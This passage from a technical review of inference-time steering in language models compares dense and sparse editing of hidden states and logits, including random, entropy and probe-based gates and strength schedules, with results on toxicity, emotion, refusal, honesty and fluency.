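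Ratings by another model capture more aspects of coherence, and Macocco and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings of about 1,200 texts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge model and the human gave the same fluency score in 85% of cases. Agreement on instruction following was lower, at 69%. Much of the gap came from prompts like "explain a belief", where a model would define the word "belief" and the judge model accepted this but the human raters didn't.

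In the first stage that Braun and colleagues describe, a summary reads well but contains invented facts. Even a reliable fluency rating misses these errors, so someone has to compare the summary with its source.

### Why a damaged cache can't be the whole explanation

Logit edits don't corrupt the cache, so if dense logit edits can also ruin a text, a corrupted cache isn't necessary for the damage.

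Temperature provides a simple example. This common setting divides every logit by a number T before softmax:

z' = z / T

Setting the temperature T to 0.5 doubles each logit, the same as adding the bias b = z at every token. This squares the odds between any two tokens, so the model becomes much more likely to pick the most probable one. Johnson and colleagues generated 12,000 texts with 11 models and sorted them by how much their sentences repeated. At T = 1, where the logits are unchanged, about 7% of texts fell into the repetitive classes. At temperatures below about 0.5, more than half did. For one prompt, the most common output of Llama-3.1-70B at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 was a text stuck in a single repeating pattern.

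Most of these models are old or small, and chat models may loop less often. But looping doesn't require errors in the cache. Once a phrase has repeated, the cache accurately records the repetitive text, and the model continues from there.

Editing the logits at every token can also make the content worse. Zhang and colleagues tested VCD, which adjusts the logits at each step by comparing them with those from a second, altered run. On the descriptions they tested, VCD raised the share of answers with an invented object from 36.4% to 43.6% in LLaVA and from 29.0% to 36.5% in Qwen. VCD improved other scores, however, and this test measured accuracy, not fluency. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GeDi more than doubled perplexity, although perplexity alone is weak evidence that the text got worse.

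The cache could still be one of several causes. A hidden-state edit can harm a text in every way a logit edit can, and it can also change the stored keys and values. Vitenko found little change through the cache, but only for sparse edits at paragraph breaks. Rebuilding the cache from the unedited model after each token would show how much the cache contributes to the damage when edits are dense. If the text broke down just as often with the rebuilt cache, the damage would have to come from the words the edits selected.

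## Editing fewer tokens, or editing them with varying strength

Most of the hidden-state edits described so far add the same vector at the same strength to every token they cover. A more selective method decides at each step t whether to edit and how strongly. For hidden states and logits, respectively, the edit becomes:

h_t ← h_t + g_t α_t v

z_t ← z_t + g_t b_t

The gate g_t is 1 if the method edits token t and 0 if it doesn't, and α_t is the strength of the edit. Dense editing with a fixed vector sets g_t = 1 and α_t = α at every generated token. At the other extreme, the one-time cache edit acts once, before the answer begins.

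### A coin flip for each token

The simplest gate ignores the text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, draw it at random:

g_t = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0

α_t = α

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One task was to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, and the other was to make continuations of neutral prompts express fear or sadness. They built each steering vector from ten sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in examples with the property than in examples without it. They chose α for editing at every token and kept it fixed as they lowered p.

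On Llama, editing half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction that came from editing all of them. The emotions needed denser editing, with 70% of tokens giving over 75% of the full gain. For Gemma, the table shows how far a classifier's average toxicity score fell and how far the average probability of fear rose:

| p | Toxicity reduction | Fear gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
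| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Editing a tenth of the tokens achieved 46% of the toxicity reduction at p = 0.9, but only 5% of the fear gain. This may be because changing a few words can make a text less toxic, whereas the fear edit has to make a neutral topic frightening and keep it frightening.

In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose with p. Editing half the tokens kept 90% of the effect seen at p = 0.9, so sparse editing looks like an improvement for that task. On the fear task, lowering p at a fixed α also makes the effect much weaker, so a fair comparison would raise α for the sparser edit until its effect matched that of the denser one. When Eshraghi and colleagues searched for the best α at each p on this task, it rose as p fell, so a stronger edit has to make up for part of the reduction in edited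 tokens.

Every edited run also used three corrections to protect fluency. They restored the hidden state's original length, limited how far it could point along the steering vector, and penalised repeated tokens. On part of the Gemma toxicity test, these corrections lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. Because the effect is so large, we can learn little from these results about random editing without the corrections.

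High-scoring text didn't always make sense either. With half the tokens edited, one continuation of "Keep in mind this" changed topic from an old blog post to COVID and included "I'm scared of dying so please don't die". The classifier gave it a 98% probability of fear, the same as it gave the densely edited version.

A second random gate makes one choice per text. With probability p, it edits every token in an opening window of 32 or 64 tokens, and otherwise it edits nothing. The paper defines this window as part of the prompt, but the share of generated tokens it reports as edited fits a window at the start of the answer. At the same p, this gate had less effect than one that chooses separately for each token. But at p = 0.5 it leaves about half of the texts unedited, which lowers its average effect.

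If the unedited texts contribute no gain, we can estimate the effect on the edited ones by dividing the average by p. With a 64-token window and p = 0.5, this gives a fear gain of about 0.18 for texts in which the edit covered roughly half the tokens. Editing a random half of the tokens gave 0.108. For toxicity, the two gains are about equal, at 0.22 and 0.24. An unbroken run of edits at the start may therefore work better for fear than the same number of scattered edits, although this is inferred from averages and not tested directly.

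### Choosing the uncertain steps

Random selection ignores whether an edit could change the next word. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, instead edit the logits only where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

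E_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

g_t = 1 if E_t > τ, otherwise 0

b_t(v) = β V(text so far, v)

V is a value model, a second language model trained to estimate how good the finished answer will be if the next token is v. It scores only the ten most likely candidate tokens at each edited step.

The training data were about 117,000 answers, each with a single score from a reward model. Older methods trained V to predict the whole answer's score at every token. After the first few tokens, its values became nearly constant, so they barely distinguished between candidates. Hu and colleagues required only that the average of V over the answer match the score, so its values could differ from token to token. When they inserted nonsense or empty filler into answers, the new model gave the damaged tokens clearly lower values in 84% to 93% of cases.

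They then compared four kinds of gate on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions:

- The random gate edits each token with a fixed probability.
- The positional gate edits only the first w tokens.
- The attention gate looks at how far back the previous token attended, on the theory that long-range attention precedes a turning point.
- The entropy gate edits where entropy is high. A variant looks for a sudden rise in entropy instead.

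The plain entropy gate did best for nearly every share of tokens edited, while the random gate did poorly throughout. The positional gate was competitive on harmful requests when it edited few tokens, but it was worse on ordinary instructions. This is consistent with where the entropy gate made its edits, mostly near the beginning of the answer for harmful requests and throughout the answer for ordinary ones.

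Hu and colleagues interpret uncertain steps as critical decisions for safety and helpfulness. At least part of the advantage of editing at these steps has a simpler explanation. The bias of 1.5 that put "Canberra" ahead of "Sydney" would raise a token's probability from 1% to only 4%, so it would rarely change the choice at steps where the model is almost certain. A random gate makes many of its edits at those steps, so it would do worse even if uncertain tokens were no more important than others.

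Across most models, editing between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. The table compares the entropy gate with editing every token. The reward model's scores have no fixed scale and can be negative, while GPT-4o scored 100 answers per test from 1 to 10:

| Model and test | Reward: no edit | Reward: every token | Reward: uncertain tokens | GPT-4o: no edit | GPT-4o: every token | GPT-4o: uncertain tokens |
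|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
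| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

On harmful requests, sparse editing kept nearly all of the benefit of dense editing, but its reward-model scores were slightly lower for all three models. On ordinary instructions, sparse editing had higher reward-model scores than dense editing for both Qwen models. Its GPT-4o scores were higher for all three models, though by only 0.08 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The GPT-4o scores are a more independent check because the reward models used for training and evaluation come from the same family.

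Hu and colleagues attribute the losses from dense editing on the Qwen models to errors in the value model and to conflicts between its scores and the language model's predictions. As with other logit edits, a corrupted cache can't explain these losses. When they raised β, dense editing could make answers to ordinary instructions considerably worse, while sparse editing tolerated stronger guidance.

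Editing fewer tokens can also save a lot of computation. Scoring ten candidates with a value model as large as the main model takes about ten extra passes per token, so editing a fifth of the tokens reduces this to an average of about two. Adding a fixed steering vector takes almost no computation, so skipping tokens saves little.

### Lowering the strength as the text goes on

A method can also vary the strength continuously, without an on-off gate. An edit may need to be strong at first and weaker later, because the generated words themselves start to carry the property. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared four schedules for an answer of up to M tokens:

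| Schedule | Strength at step i |
|---|---|
| Start | α_1 = c, then 0 |
| Fixed | α_i = c |
| Diminishing | α_i = c (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)) |
| Dynamic | α_i = min(KL_i, 2) |

KL_i measures how much a strong edit would change the next-token probabilities. The dynamic method computes it in four steps:

1. Run the model once without the edit and once with it at a strength of 2.
2. In each run, take the most likely tokens that together hold at least a set share of the probability, such as 40%, and combine the two sets.
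3. Rescale both runs' probabilities over the combined set so that each adds up to one.
4. Compute the KL divergence between them, cap it at 2 and use the result as the strength.

Suppose the edit should make the model answer in Italian. At first, the unedited run gives an English word a probability of 90% and an Italian word 10%, and the strong edit reverses these figures. The divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76, so the method edits strongly. Later, when the answer is already in Italian, both runs may put most of their probability on the same Italian word. The combined set then contains only that word, the divergence is zero, and the method doesn't edit.

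Scalena and colleagues tested the schedules on Mistral 7B Instruct. They added vectors for language, safety and formality to the outputs of the attention heads in every layer. Editing only the first step mostly failed, except for properties that the model's answers already had. For example, when asked in English to name two desert biomes, the model began with "Due", the Italian word for "two", but without further edits the answer continued in English as "Due to the arid climate".

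A fixed strength of 1 gave a fluent Italian answer to the same question, but a strength of 4 produced nonsense made of Italian words. The diminishing schedule kept more fluency at the same initial strength. The right strength still varied between properties, with Italian, French and Spanish needing little and Chinese and unsafe content needing more.

In tests that combined a language with unsafe or informal content, the dynamic schedule usually gave the best balance between control and perplexity. Its strength dropped sharply after the first few tokens, which suggests that even the diminishing schedule edits the middle of the answer more than necessary, though the evidence comes from a single model.

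### Reading the strength from the hidden state

The dynamic schedule has to run the model several times per step. A cheaper signal is the hidden state's position along the steering direction, ρ_t = h_t · v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one. Herbster and colleagues get a boundary m from a probe, in this case a logistic regression that separates honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones. Their gate is:

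g_t = 1 if ρ_t < m, otherwise 0

They combine it with two rules for the amount to add along v̂. The first moves every state below the boundary to the same target, s. The second reflects the state across the boundary, so a state far below it moves further than one just below:

target rule: s − ρ_t, with s = μ + ασ

mirror rule: 2α(m − ρ_t)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ for answers with the wanted property.

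Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set a different goal. They add as much of the vector as they can while the hidden state still resembles states from examples with the wanted behaviour:

α_t = the largest α for which distance(h_t + αv) ≤ ε

The method first projects the states onto the few directions in which the examples vary most. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it lies in a direction where the examples vary little. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples fall. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in the strength α, which the method can solve directly. If no strength brings the state within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It edits only layers where the steering vector separates the two groups of examples well.

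Vogels and colleagues compare this with MERA, another 2025 method, which raises a state to a fixed level λ and leaves it alone if it is already higher. A one-dimensional example shows how much each rule adds. Let the boundary and λ both be 5, the target 10 and the upper limit of the normal range 14, with α = 1 for the mirror rule:

| Token's position | MERA | Target rule | Mirror rule | In-distribution rule |
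|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The in-distribution rule pushes even a state that is already past the boundary, so it varies the edit's strength without making the edit sparse. Under the target rule, the size of the edit jumps at the boundary, because a state at 4.9 moves by 5.1 and a state at 5.1 doesn't move. The mirror rule moves the state at 4.9 by only 0.2.

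### Whether adapting to the hidden state helps

Vogels and colleagues tested full-text answers from six models on three behaviours: refusal, hallucination and preference for immediate rewards. They measured the net share of answers lacking the wanted behaviour that the edit corrected. If an edit made things worse overall, the score is negative and gives the share of good answers it spoiled. These averages over the six models come from their results:

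| Strength | Refusal: corrected | Refusal: perplexity | Other two: corrected | Other two: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 84% | 5.1 | 5% | 3.9 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 66% | 5.9 | 7% | 3.9 |
| MERA | −22% | 14.5 | 38% | 4.2 |
| In-distribution | 86% | 5.8 | 39% | 4.2 |

The in-distribution rule did well on all three behaviours, but a simpler method did about as well on each. A fixed strength of 1 nearly matched it on refusal and gave lower perplexity, and MERA matched it on the other two. MERA failed on refusal, possibly because the experimenters had tuned its λ on a spam-detection task. On Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average strength was 0.27 or 0.28 for all three behaviours, while the in-distribution rule used 0.12 for refusal and up to 0.33 for the others.

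The in-distribution rule's lead over fixed strengths on the other two behaviours is harder to interpret. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed edit averaged only 0.08 over all layers and tokens, so the rule edited much more in total. A larger fixed strength might have narrowed the gap.

In single replies, the probe gate also had no clear advantage. When Herbster and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, honesty fell from 93 to 24 out of 100 and compassion from 81 to 25. Each cell in the table gives the trait score after the edit, followed by the coherence score:

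| Rule | Honesty, prompt and answer edited | Honesty, answer only | Compassion, prompt and answer edited | Compassion, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 75 / 89 | 38 / 91 | 78 / 87 | 62 / 93 |
| Target rule | 77 / 87 | 42 / 89 | 75 / 91 | 62 / 94 |
| Mirror rule | 62 / 89 | 42 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 62 / 94 |

Whether the edit covered the whole sequence or only the answer mattered more than which rule was used. When the edit skipped the prompt, the harmful instruction stayed unedited in the cache, and honesty recovered only slightly. Editing the prompt as well changed many more cached entries, but coherence fell by at most two points in the honesty tests.

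The gate helped in longer conversations and on unrelated tasks. Over 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion, the fixed edit caused the most repetition within and between replies, and the mirror rule caused the least. The fixed edit also made replies less coherent as the compassion conversations went on. On tests of general ability, the fixed edit reduced performance even at its best settings, while the mirror rule preserved it best.

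These edits were strong, with the best target for honesty 36 standard deviations above the mean. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation was measured on averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Still, the result shows that a gated edit can keep the text fluent without aiming for the normal range, which is what the in-distribution rule aims for.

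### What each rule requires

The rules differ in how much a developer has to prepare and in how much they slow down generation:

| Rule | Preparation beyond a steering vector | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | None | Almost none |
| Entropy gate on logits | A trained value model (no steering vector) | About ten value-model passes at each edited step |
| Dynamic strength | None | One run without the edit and one strong run per property |
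| In-distribution strength | Means and spreads from examples, for each layer | A small calculation per layer |
| Probe boundary | A probe, trained here on 50 scenarios | One dot product |

The entropy requires no preparation, since the model already produces the probabilities. A developer could use it to gate a steering vector without the value model, although Hu and colleagues leave this for future work. The gate would have to be set before the edited layer runs, so the entropy would have to come from an extra pass or from the previous step.

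Eshraghi and colleagues argue that any selective gate should first beat a random one that edits the same share of tokens. Hu and colleagues made that comparison for logits. The reported tests of the probe boundary compare it only with fixed edits at every token, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right tokens and how much from editing fewer of them.

### Where fewer edits fall short

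Sparse editing suits a correction that can succeed at any of several points. Suppose each of k tokens is edited independently with probability p. If one edit is enough, the correction succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If all k tokens must be edited, the probability is p^k. With p = 0.5 and k = 5, these are 97% and 3%. Real texts fall in between, because the model often continues a property once it has appeared. The fear results on Gemma are closer to the case where every token must be edited than the toxicity results are, and the "Due" example shows that a single edited word can fail to establish the language.

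A selective gate can also miss the token that matters. In the example of the Australian capital, the entropy is about 0.83 with natural logarithms, below the threshold of around 1 that Hu and colleagues found worked best across their models. The gate would stay closed, and the model would still answer "Sydney". A choice between only two tokens, such as "yes" and "no", can never open the gate, because its entropy is at most log 2, or about 0.69, even when both are equally likely. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also edit more ordinary words and still miss tokens where the model is confidently wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects on what follows.

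The probe boundary can also fail in the opposite direction, by causing edits to text that needs none. On Llama, many hidden states from ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty boundary. The target rule moved these states a long way, which reduced the model's general ability. The mirror rule did less harm because it barely moves a state just below the boundary. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target rule preserved general ability with the same kind of gate. A developer therefore has to check the boundary on ordinary text for each model.
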